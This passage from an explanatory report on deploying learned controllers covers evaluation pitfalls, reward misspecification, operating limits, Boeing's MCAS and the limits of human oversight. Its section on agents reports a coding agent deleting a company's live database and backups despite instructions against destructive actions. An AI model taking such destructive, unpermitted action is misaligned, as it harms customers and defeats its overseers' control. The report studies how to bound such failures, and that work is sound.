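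Off-policy evaluation can even favour an absurd policy. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of never treating critically ill patients. Suppose 900 patients are mildly ill, need no treatment and all survive, while 100 are critically ill and get treatment, and 40 of those die. On the AI Clinician's scale, the doctors score 92. All the critically ill patients were treated, so none of them matches the policy. An estimate that averages only over matching patients uses just the 900 mild cases and gives the policy a perfect score of 100.

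### Tests on patients

A prospective test avoids these problems by using the policy and measuring what happens. *Quantifying the impact* describes an intermediate step, in which researchers showed doctors 24 patient scenarios to see how the AI Clinician's advice affected their prescriptions. Such a study can show whether doctors follow the advice, but not whether patients benefit.

Insulin dosing is an easier place to start than sepsis treatment because glucose readings a few hours after each dose give the software much more frequent feedback than survival at 90 days. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a trial in 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, and none had severe hypoglycemia. But the trial had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway. The researchers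 call the results preliminary.

More recent work still relies heavily on records and simulation. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) describes an insulin policy trained on the records of 5,228 patients. Its estimated reward was higher than the doctors' by 1.29 on the researchers' own test patients, but by only 0.39 on an outside group. In a separate comparison, it did about as well as senior clinicians or better. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes a learned controller that its developers tested on virtual patients.

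These studies justify larger trials, but not yet letting a learned policy set doses on its own, especially when good evidence from randomised trials already supports conventional insulin controllers.

### Learning on the live process

Learning to control data-centre cooling is safer, because operators can reverse most mistakes within minutes. Google's system began by recommending settings. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on historical sensor data to forecast how settings would affect energy use, temperature and pressure. It reports that following the recommendations reduced the energy used for cooling by 40%.

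Operators found the recommendations too much work to carry out, so they asked whether the system could act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that now does. Every five minutes, it forecasts the effects of many possible actions, discards those it is unsure about and sends the best remaining one to the data centre, where local software checks it again. Cooling was 12% more efficient than the historical baseline when direct control began, and about 30% more efficient nine months later, after the system had collected more data.

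Both sets of figures come from the company, and a comparison with past performance can include gains from other changes. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the 40% claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public evidence doesn't rule out a controller that only forecasts and optimises.

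The survey does count a later experiment on two commercial cooling plants, one at a university and one in a building with shops and flats. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) had no accurate simulator, so they trained the software on the plants themselves and retrained it every day. For three months at each site, the software alternated daily with the existing rule-based controller. They ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

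The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplied the existing controller, so this isn't an independent evaluation. But alternating days makes it much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. The team had also tuned the existing rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. The tests took place as the seasons changed, and the savings were smaller on hot days, when the equipment was already running near full capacity and the controller had fewer choices.

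Learning on a live plant is slow, because readings every five minutes give only about 300 examples a day. Data from the existing rules helped less than the team expected, because those rules had kept many settings constant. The model learned to forecast energy use from the weather and demand alone, so its forecasts were accurate but no help in choosing an action. The team eventually trained it only on data from days when it had been in control, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data.

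To learn about unfamiliar actions, the controller had to try some of them. The researchers trained several networks and measured uncertainty by how much their forecasts differed. The controller usually favoured actions with low forecast energy use and little uncertainty, but sometimes it favoured actions for which the forecasts differed more. This exploration uses some extra energy in a cooling plant, but in intensive care it could kill a patient.

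More recent results are promising but limited. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, which reported energy savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre from a controller trained on records. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments.

### When the reward leaves something out

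A controller can learn to maximize its reward and still do the wrong thing if the reward omits or undervalues something its designers care about. This problem is called reward misspecification. For example, a cooling controller rewarded only for saving energy could earn a high reward by switching the cooling off and letting people overheat.

Wear is easier to miss. Suppose switching off a chiller, the machine that cools the water, saves $3 of electricity whenever demand dips, but each restart causes $10 of wear. A controller that does this 30 times a day saves $90 in electricity and causes $300 of wear. If its score counts only electricity, the score can keep improving until the chiller breaks down.

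Luo and colleagues based the reward on energy use alone, so they protected comfort and equipment with separate constraints, 59 on the controller's actions and 24 on the plant's measurements. One constraint stopped the chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours. In the example above, that limit would cut restarts to 12 a day and the net loss from $210 to $84. Including the $10 cost of a restart in the reward would remove the incentive for these restarts, but only if somebody knows that cost. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get suitable penalties from the people who ran the buildings.

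The constraints were difficult to write too. Building managers could recognise a bad situation when they saw one, but had never had to list every possible one in advance. Some constraints conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Others prohibited things the old controller did routinely. The engineers also stopped using the learned model to decide how many chillers to run, and wrote a rule for it instead.

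The Darmstadt team included a penalty in the reward for switching machines on, to account for wear. They also made each engine run for at least three hours at a time, because the manufacturer specifies a minimum average run of that length. In simulation, the learned controller still cut the engines' average run from 15.6 hours to 4.4. The shorter runs may be worth it for cheaper heat, or the penalty may be too small. The reward can't be used to tell which, because it already assumes how much wear matters. The factory would have to compare the engines' repair bills over several years.

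## Limits on what the system may do

The fifth premise is that the harm from any error is bounded. A penalty in the reward can't guarantee this, because a learned controller will take a penalized action whenever the predicted gain outweighs the penalty. Engineers therefore set operating limits, which are fixed bounds that other software or hardware enforces regardless of the model's output.

### Caps on single actions and on totals

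Suppose a plant lets its maintenance software buy parts without approval, up to $5,000 an order. The cap stops it from buying a $90,000 motor by mistake. But at 5 p.m. one Friday, a fault stops new orders from appearing in the stock records. The records show an empty shelf and no delivery on the way, so the software orders a $5,000 bearing every hour. By 9 a.m. on Monday it has placed 64 orders, each within the cap, for a total of $320,000.

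A cumulative cap limits total spending. If the software can spend no more than $15,000 in any seven days, it stops after three bearings. The seven days should be a moving window, because under a calendar-week cap the software could spend $15,000 late on Sunday and another $15,000 after midnight. A company with 40 plants also needs a cap for all of them together, or 40 copies of the software with the same fault could spend $600,000 in a week.

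In a physical process, the total that matters is often the equipment's final position. A controller that can close a valve by only 5 percentage points at a time can still close a fully open valve in 20 steps. If the pump overheats when the valve is less than 30% open, the limit should keep it at least 30% open, however many steps the controller takes. The limits on total insulin delivery work similarly.

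Engineers can also cap how fast the system changes a setting. If the valve can close by only 2 percentage points a minute, it takes 35 minutes to go from fully open to 30% open, and someone may notice in that time. The same cap would delay a correct response to a burst pipe, so emergency closure needs a separate route.

Caps don't catch small errors or failures to act, and they block some correct actions. If four pumps really need bearings in one week and the cap is three orders, the fourth order has to wait for a person to approve it.

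### Sensors that have to agree

Many wrong actions start with a wrong reading, so one possible limit is to let the software act only when two sensors agree. If each sensor is dangerously wrong in one hour out of 1,000, and their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in a million hours.

The same technician may calibrate both sensors, or the same leak may soak both. If one fault in ten affects both, they will be wrong together about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often as if their faults were independent. Sensors of different kinds, such as one for vibration and one for temperature, have fewer faults in common.

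When two sensors disagree, the software can't tell which is right, so it has to stop relying on them until someone checks. With three, it can continue with the two that agree. Extra sensors don't help if the model draws the wrong conclusion from correct readings.

### A separate system that can only stop the process

A factory pump might have a temperature switch that cuts power to the motor when the bearing gets too hot. The switch has its own sensor and wiring and takes no instructions from the model, so an error in the model can't disable it. Engineers can test the switch thoroughly because it does only one thing. However, it protects only against dangers that raise the bearing's temperature, so it wouldn't stop the controller from sending the wrong chemical through a cool pump.

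Such systems also stop machines needlessly. Suppose a plant has 1,000 pumps, each sensor wrongly signals danger once in 20 years, and each misses 1% of real dangers. If faults are unrelated and the plant repairs them quickly, the choice of arrangement has a large effect:

| Arrangement on each pump | Needless stops a year, all pumps | Real dangers missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 50 | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can stop the pump | 100 | 0.01% |
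| Two sensors, both must agree | Almost none | 2% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | Almost none | 0.03% |

If a needless stop costs $10,000, letting either of two sensors stop the pump costs $500,000 a year more than using one. With 20 real dangers a year across the plant, the second sensor prevents about one missed danger every five years, so it is worth adding only if a missed danger costs more than about $2.5 million. A third sensor gives most of the protection with hardly any needless stops, so it may well be the cheapest choice.

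A high share of stops may be needless even when the setting is right, because the action threshold is low when a stop does little harm and an accident would do a lot. But staff who have repeatedly restarted the same pump after needless stops may be tempted to disconnect the switch. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, warns of a similar problem with AI, where false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime, distract operators and lead them into further errors.

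### When stopping does harm

Stopping a pump needlessly usually costs only money, but a ventilator that stops can kill a patient within minutes. The ventilator therefore needs a fallback mode that keeps delivering air at fixed settings and calls a nurse.

Disconnecting a power line cuts off the people it serves and can also overload other lines. Suppose three lines share a load of 240 megawatts equally, and each can carry up to 110. If a safety system needlessly disconnects one, the other two have to carry 120 each. Their own safety systems then correctly disconnect them to protect them from the overload, and the whole area loses power.

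For processes like these, engineers need to decide in advance what should take over from the AI. CISA recommends that operators of critical infrastructure be able to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and that they set performance and safety thresholds for doing so. Manual control works only if people still know how to run the process, and CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose those skills.

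### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture provides a safer alternative to a shutdown. It combines a complex controller, which performs better but is less reliable, with a simple one that performs worse but has been checked much more rigorously. The lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* show separate switching logic that checks for safety and switches control to the simple controller when necessary. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral dissertation, traces the idea to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who chaired the dissertation committee.

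The switching logic doesn't require knowledge of how the complex controller works. Similarly, anyone can check that a list of numbers is in order by comparing each number with the next, without knowing how a program sorted it.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a tank overflows at 200 cm, and the worst the complex controller can do is make the level rise by 2 cm a second. The switching logic checks the level every 5 seconds, and the simple controller then takes 10 seconds to stop the rise. The latest safe level for switching is

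limit − fastest rise × (time between checks + time to stop the rise),

which is 200 − 2 × (5 + 10), or 170 cm. The complex controller can do anything it likes below that level, including things nobody foresaw, and the tank won't overflow.

This guarantee depends on the numbers being right. If the valve gets stiff and takes 20 seconds to stop the rise, the level could reach 220 cm. If the level sensor reads 40 cm too low, the system switches controllers at a true level of 210 cm, after the tank has overflowed. A wider margin would help in both cases, but the plant would use less of the tank and rely on the simple controller more often.

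Simplex also works only if the simple controller can still return the system to safety when it takes over. A patient who has already had too much insulin needs sugar, which an insulin controller can't supply. The switch also doesn't respond to bad decisions that keep the system inside the safety boundary. For example, the short engine runs in the Darmstadt factory might wear out the engines without bringing the heating system near a dangerous temperature.

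### Staged rollout, undo and automatic halts

A plant can limit the damage from new software by installing it on a few machines first. If an update stops every pump it reaches, a plant with 1,000 pumps that starts with 20 loses only those 20. A small trial can easily miss a rarer fault. If the software fails on one pump in 200 each week, a one-week trial on 20 pumps has about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, compared with 63% for a trial on 200. A trial in warm weather also won't reveal a fault that appears only in freezing weather. CISA advises operators to test first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that aren't in production, and only then on the live process.

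Being able to undo an action helps when someone discovers the error afterwards. A company that backs up its records every night can restore them after a mistaken deletion, although it loses whatever staff entered since the last backup. The backup has to be somewhere the acting system can't access, or one error can destroy both copies. Restoring the records doesn't help a customer who needed them while they were missing.

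An automatic halt stops the system after unusual activity. Suppose maintenance software normally places five orders a day, at random times. If it halts at 12 orders in a day, chance alone will trigger it about twice a year. A halt at 15 would happen by chance about once in 12 years, but it would let three more bad orders through when something is wrong. Real orders tend to come in clusters, for example before a planned shutdown, so needless halts would be more common than these figures suggest. The halt also can't prevent a disaster caused by the first unusual action.

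### Boeing's MCAS

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a sensor gave false readings.

MCAS followed a fixed rule based on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and used no AI or forecasting. The FAA (2020) explains that the MAX's larger engines, mounted higher and further forward than its predecessor's, made the control column feel too light at high angles of attack. At those angles, MCAS therefore tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

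The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from just one could activate MCAS. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, reports that the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right on the Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and that the gap reached 59 degrees on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. Boeing had intended every MAX to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed, but the FAA found that the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

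Boeing also gave MCAS more power as the design progressed. According to KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, as quoted by AirInsight, Boeing extended the system to lower speeds and raised its largest command to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. Boeing had rated unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the NTSB, Boeing reassessed the hazards in a simulator after revising MCAS in 2016 and left the rating unchanged. A higher rating would have required a more rigorous analysis of how the system could fail.

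The 2.5-degree limit applied to each command, not to the total movement. Pilots could reverse a command with a switch on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS gave another command five seconds after they released the switch, however far the stabiliser had already moved. If each command moved the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilots reversed only 2, it would be 5 degrees out of position after ten commands, twice the limit. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS gave more than 20 commands in about the last six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few.

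Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to stop this. In line with FAA guidance, it assumed they would easily recognise an unwanted command and correct it immediately. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the assumed response time was three seconds and that the Lion Air pilots took longer. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, without the sensor failure that could cause it. On the real flights, the bad sensor also produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

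KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes how another crew handled the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, and the captain cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew flew on to Jakarta and landed safely. But the captain didn't report the stick shaker or the stabiliser problem, and the cut-out switches were back in their normal position after landing. The engineers who examined the aircraft that night therefore lacked the most useful evidence of the fault.

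The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cut-out switches. Cutting the power stopped further commands but left the stabiliser out of position, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard on the column. According to the NTSB, relying on preliminary data, the power seems to have been on again about 32 seconds before the crash, and MCAS then gave one more command. An off switch is not enough protection if the system has already done too much by the time someone uses it.

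Boeing's revised software adds the missing limits. MCAS no longer acts if the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and the readings on both flights that crashed differed by far more. It can give only one command each time the angle becomes high, and it stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. The FAA required Boeing to show that safe flight after a sensor failure would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. The FAA had approved the original design, so it was partly correcting its own work, though regulators in other countries reviewed the same data.

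The accidents had other causes. A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and nobody detected the error during installation. If both sensors had come from that shop with the same error, the new comparison between them would not have detected it.

The limits on MCAS failed for reasons that would apply to any automatic system, although the case does not show how often a learned model will choose a wrong action. A plant that lets its software close valves further or more often has to repeat the safety assessment for the total effect. If that assessment relies on an operator to step in, the plant should test operators on the whole failure, including all the alarms that would sound at once.

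### Agents as actuators

The actuator in an insulin system can do little except deliver insulin, whereas a language-model agent can do anything its account allows, including deleting a company's records if the account has that permission.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, wrote that a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. By his account, the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with login credentials during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held the database. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes his account that a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted both the volume and the backups stored with it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's customers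 lost reservations, and that some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect cars.

Crane puts only part of the blame on the model. He says that Railway's system required no confirmation and that nothing restricted the agent's credentials to test data. He thinks the industry is connecting agents to live systems faster than it is building the necessary protections. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) puts the outage at more than 30 hours and reports that others thought user error might have contributed. These explanations are compatible, since someone at PocketOS presumably chose what the agent could access.

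Nearly all the details come from Crane, who had a commercial interest in who was blamed. Reports differ on how much data he recovered. The Indian Express's *‘No warning, no confirmation’* describes a partial backup with significant gaps, while Geo News's *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later. Many articles quoted a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its earlier output even when that explanation is false.

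It seems clear that the agent had been given written instructions not to take destructive actions without permission, and that they didn't prevent the deletion. The Indian Express quotes Crane's conclusion: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work.

Even a model that almost always follows instructions may not follow them reliably enough. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and ignore an instruction once in every 100,000 actions, they will ignore one about every ten days.

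The systems a model acts on therefore have to enforce its permissions. A maintenance agent's account might allow it to read the plant's records and draft orders but not delete anything. The purchasing system would enforce the $15,000 weekly cap, and the agent's account could not change it. Backups would be kept under a separate account, and permanent deletion would require approval. With these limits, PocketOS would have kept its database even if its agent had still made a mistake.

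The agent can still do harm with the permissions it has. It could order the wrong bearing every week without reaching the cap, or draft a convincing work order for a healthy pump. Tight permissions also make an agent less useful, and each time they block it, users have a reason to loosen them. The company needs to review the permissions regularly because the worst case depends on everything the account can now do, not on the task it was set up for.

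### Safety decisions in critical infrastructure

The guidance from CISA and its partners covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment in places such as power stations and water works. The agencies, from seven countries, say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, mainly because the models can invent plausible but false information.

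Models have improved a great deal since the agencies published this in December 2025, but the agencies also point out that AI systems may be too slow for processes with strict timing, may not meet the safety standards for critical equipment, and can be hard to audit. Greater accuracy wouldn't solve these problems. The temperature switch on the pump has none of them, and replacing it with a language model would gain very little.

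The agencies are more open to AI in other roles. They say forecasting models are typically used in systems close to the equipment, where they can warn of a fault or recommend maintenance. Language models are typically used in business systems, on data copied out of the plant. In the agencies' example of a maintenance system, the AI can read plant data but can't change anything. They also prefer to have the plant send data out, so that the AI has no permanent connection into it. This limits the AI's access through the network, just as a restricted account limits an agent's.

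Where AI controls equipment, CISA advises operators to limit how much it does without a person involved. It also advises them to cover possible AI failures in their existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI, and to log the AI's actions under a separate identity so that investigators can distinguish its actions from a person's. The guidance is voluntary and presents no data on how well these measures work, though most are standard engineering practice.

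The agencies hold people ultimately responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. They also acknowledge that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before the operators notice it. The operators are then responsible for an outcome they may have had no chance to prevent.

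## Whether a person can oversee automatic action

The sixth premise is that a person can notice and correct what the operating limits miss. People often make a stronger claim, that automatic action is safe as long as someone can override it. Both depend on the person's role, how much time they have, and whether they still know how to do the job themselves.

### Four forms of oversight

Suppose maintenance software wants to order a bearing. A planner could oversee the order in four ways:

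| Form of oversight | What happens to the order | If the planner isn't paying attention |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | It waits until the planner releases it | It keeps waiting |
| Veto | It goes out in an hour unless the planner stops it | It goes out |
| Supervision | It goes out at once, while the planner watches the orders and can halt the software | Bad orders keep going out |
| Audit | It goes out at once, and the planner later reviews a sample of orders | The same mistake can repeat for months |

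Requiring approval is the only form of oversight that stops an action when the person isn't paying attention. Stopping is fine for a bearing but could be dangerous for an insulin dose. An audit can't recall a bad order, but it can lead the plant to change the rule that produced it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how oversight from a distance can cover many more decisions but reveals harm to individuals late.

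### From analysing information to choosing actions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On the factory pump, a sensor records vibration, and software forecasts that the pump will seize, recommends a new bearing and orders one. Predictive AI gathers and analyses information. Prescriptive AI also chooses the action, and an automatic intervention carries it out. Designers can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all.

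Automating more of this work seems to help until the automation fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Its main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch and three colleagues published in 2014. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of a system by how much each one automated and compared that ranking with how well people performed. The resulting score ranges from +1, if performance always improved with more automation, to −1, if it always got worse.

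| | All experiments | Experiments that went from analysing information to choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 | −0.90 |

The right-hand column covers the step from predictive to prescriptive AI. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the process, which helps them when they suddenly have to take over.

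The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure, and just two of those nine appear to belong in the right-hand column. Most of the experiments used students. The scores also show only the direction of the change, so a plant can't use them to estimate how much worse its operators would do.

Jamieson and Skraaning tested how the degree of automation affects professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews followed realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, with varying amounts of help from software. More automation did not make them significantly worse at handling failures, and it improved their situation awareness, or grasp of what the plant was doing.

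Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the software itself, but in this study a valve in the simulated plant failed while the software helping the crews kept working. They also objected that the study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. To test situation awareness, crews had to say which readings were important, not what the readings were. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion.

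The objection about the valve seems right, but operators have to deal with both kinds of failure. The nuclear experiment is the better guide when a pump's shaft cracks while the software is working properly, and it suggests that more automation need not hurt. The laboratory experiments are closer to cases where the software misjudges the shaft, although their tasks were much simpler. Neither set of findings covers language models. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argues that nobody yet knows whether the effect applies to them.

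### What an override requires

A person can prevent harm by overriding an automatic system only if they notice the error, understand it, have time to respond, still have the skill to take over, and have the authority and willingness to act. If a supervisor meets each of these five conditions 90% of the time, given that they met the earlier ones, they will correct only 59% of errors. One weak condition limits how much the others can help, because a supervisor who notices 30% of errors can't correct more than 30%, however skilled they are.

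### Noticing the error

Automation often leaves people to watch a process that hardly ever goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

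Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure until it can no longer be controlled. For example, a pump that keeps a bleeding patient's blood pressure normal can hide the bleeding.

A planner who approves recommendations has to pay attention to each one, but the recommendation can influence their judgement. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Training people about AI doesn't reliably stop them from following wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT.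 One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions with serious errors planted by the researchers. About 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

Inexperienced people seem to be more vulnerable. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study, compared how accurately people read X-rays before and after they saw an AI's feedback:

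| | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | +13.4 points | −4.8 points |
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |

If people always reacted this way, the feedback would improve accuracy overall as long as the AI was right more than 26% of the time, or more than 42% for students. A tool can therefore cause automation bias and still be worth using.

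*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a mammography experiment in which the effect was much larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap exists because right suggestions helped the radiologists, so wrong suggestions did less harm than the figures imply. But the design resembles the use of a maintenance model that performs well for its first few months and then starts making mistakes.

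People can also trust software too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias, meaning switching to the AI's wrong answer, was 3.9% among cadets and 9.0% among the public. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. A supervisor with the same tendency would cancel many useful repairs.

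### Understanding the error

Suppose software slows down a pump that sounds healthy. It may have detected wear that nobody can hear yet, or its sensor may have come loose. An operator who sees only "speed reduced" has to guess which, but one who can see the vibration record and check it with a handheld meter can probably find out.

Bainbridge thought that monitoring a computer's decisions could be impossible for a person. A computer can decide faster than a person and take more into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if a company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why that judgement should prevail when the person and the computer disagree.

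Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and other research in which they helped because checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Oversight could therefore be weakest for the complicated decisions where a second opinion would be most useful.

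### Having time to respond

Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't get that time. She argues that if a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. In her view, nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

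Approval can fail for lack of time even when nothing is urgent. A person who has to approve 400 requests in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. For comparison, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. The median time per case was 519 seconds with a language model's help and 565 seconds without it. At 519 seconds each, 400 requests would take almost 58 hours, or more than seven shifts.

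Approving a parts order is usually much easier than diagnosing a patient, so 72 seconds may be enough for most requests, but the reviewer doesn't know in advance which ones need ten minutes. Time pressure also may not be the main cause of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias among people examining tissue images, describes earlier evidence on time pressure as ambiguous.

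### Keeping the skill to take over

An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one tends to overshoot and then overcorrect, like the naive insulin controller. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a computer may have lost this skill. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

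Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire them. A hospital or factory could have the same problem a few years after introducing prescriptive software, when the staff who used to make the decisions have retired.

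### Authority and willingness to act

A night-shift technician might know that a work order is wrong but need a manager's permission to cancel it. Even with permission, the technician may have little reason to intervene. If they stop a production line needlessly, everyone will know who did it, but if they let the software make a mistake, people will probably blame the software.

Small obstacles can also discourage people from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct mistakes when corrections took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Reviewers will therefore tend to approve an action if approving takes one click and rejecting opens a long form.

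Making people feel accountable doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. *Algorithm Augmented Work* studied workers who used an algorithm to resolve support tickets. The most experienced workers were best able to make up for the algorithm's weaknesses but tended to reject its advice. Interviews suggested that they felt more accountable for what might go wrong if they followed it. Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the algorithm than without it.

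### When a human check is worse than none

A person who checks an AI's decisions will catch some errors, but will also reject some good decisions and delay all of them. Let w be the share of requests that are wrong, d the share of those that the reviewer catches, and L the loss from a wrong action. Let f be the share of correct requests that the reviewer rejects, G the loss from each such rejection, and k the cost of the check and the delay. An approval gate is worth having if

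w × d × L > (1 − w) × f × G + k.

Suppose 2% of the 400 daily requests are wrong and each wrong action costs $2,000. The reviewer also rejects 2% of the correct requests, which costs $500 each, and checking and delay cost $6 per request. The gate then saves money only if the reviewer catches at least 40% of the wrong requests. A reviewer who catches 30% costs the company $1,520 a day more than having no gate.

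In some tests, a person and a computer together have done worse than one of them alone. Goh and colleagues found that the language model did better alone than either group of physicians, including the group that could use it. These were written cases, so the result doesn't show that hospitals should let the model diagnose patients by itself. Bainbridge describes a study in which adding computer help made a system perform worse, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

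A reviewer can also let the software's mistakes through while appearing to have checked its output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people assessed criminal defendants before trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

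This makes it harder to tell who is responsible. The same work describes meaningful human control as requiring that someone can trace the system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. A reviewer with 72 seconds per request may be unable to do either, even though their name is on every approval. The engineers may also test the software less thoroughly because they expect the reviewer to catch its mistakes, and the reviewer may assume that the engineers have already caught them.

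A weak check can still be worthwhile when mistakes are expensive. If each wrong action cost $50,000 instead of $2,000, the gate would save more than it costs even if the reviewer caught only 2% of them. A person may also recognise a problem nobody anticipated, although a technician who inspects the pump is more likely to do so than someone who only rereads the model's output.

### Making oversight work better

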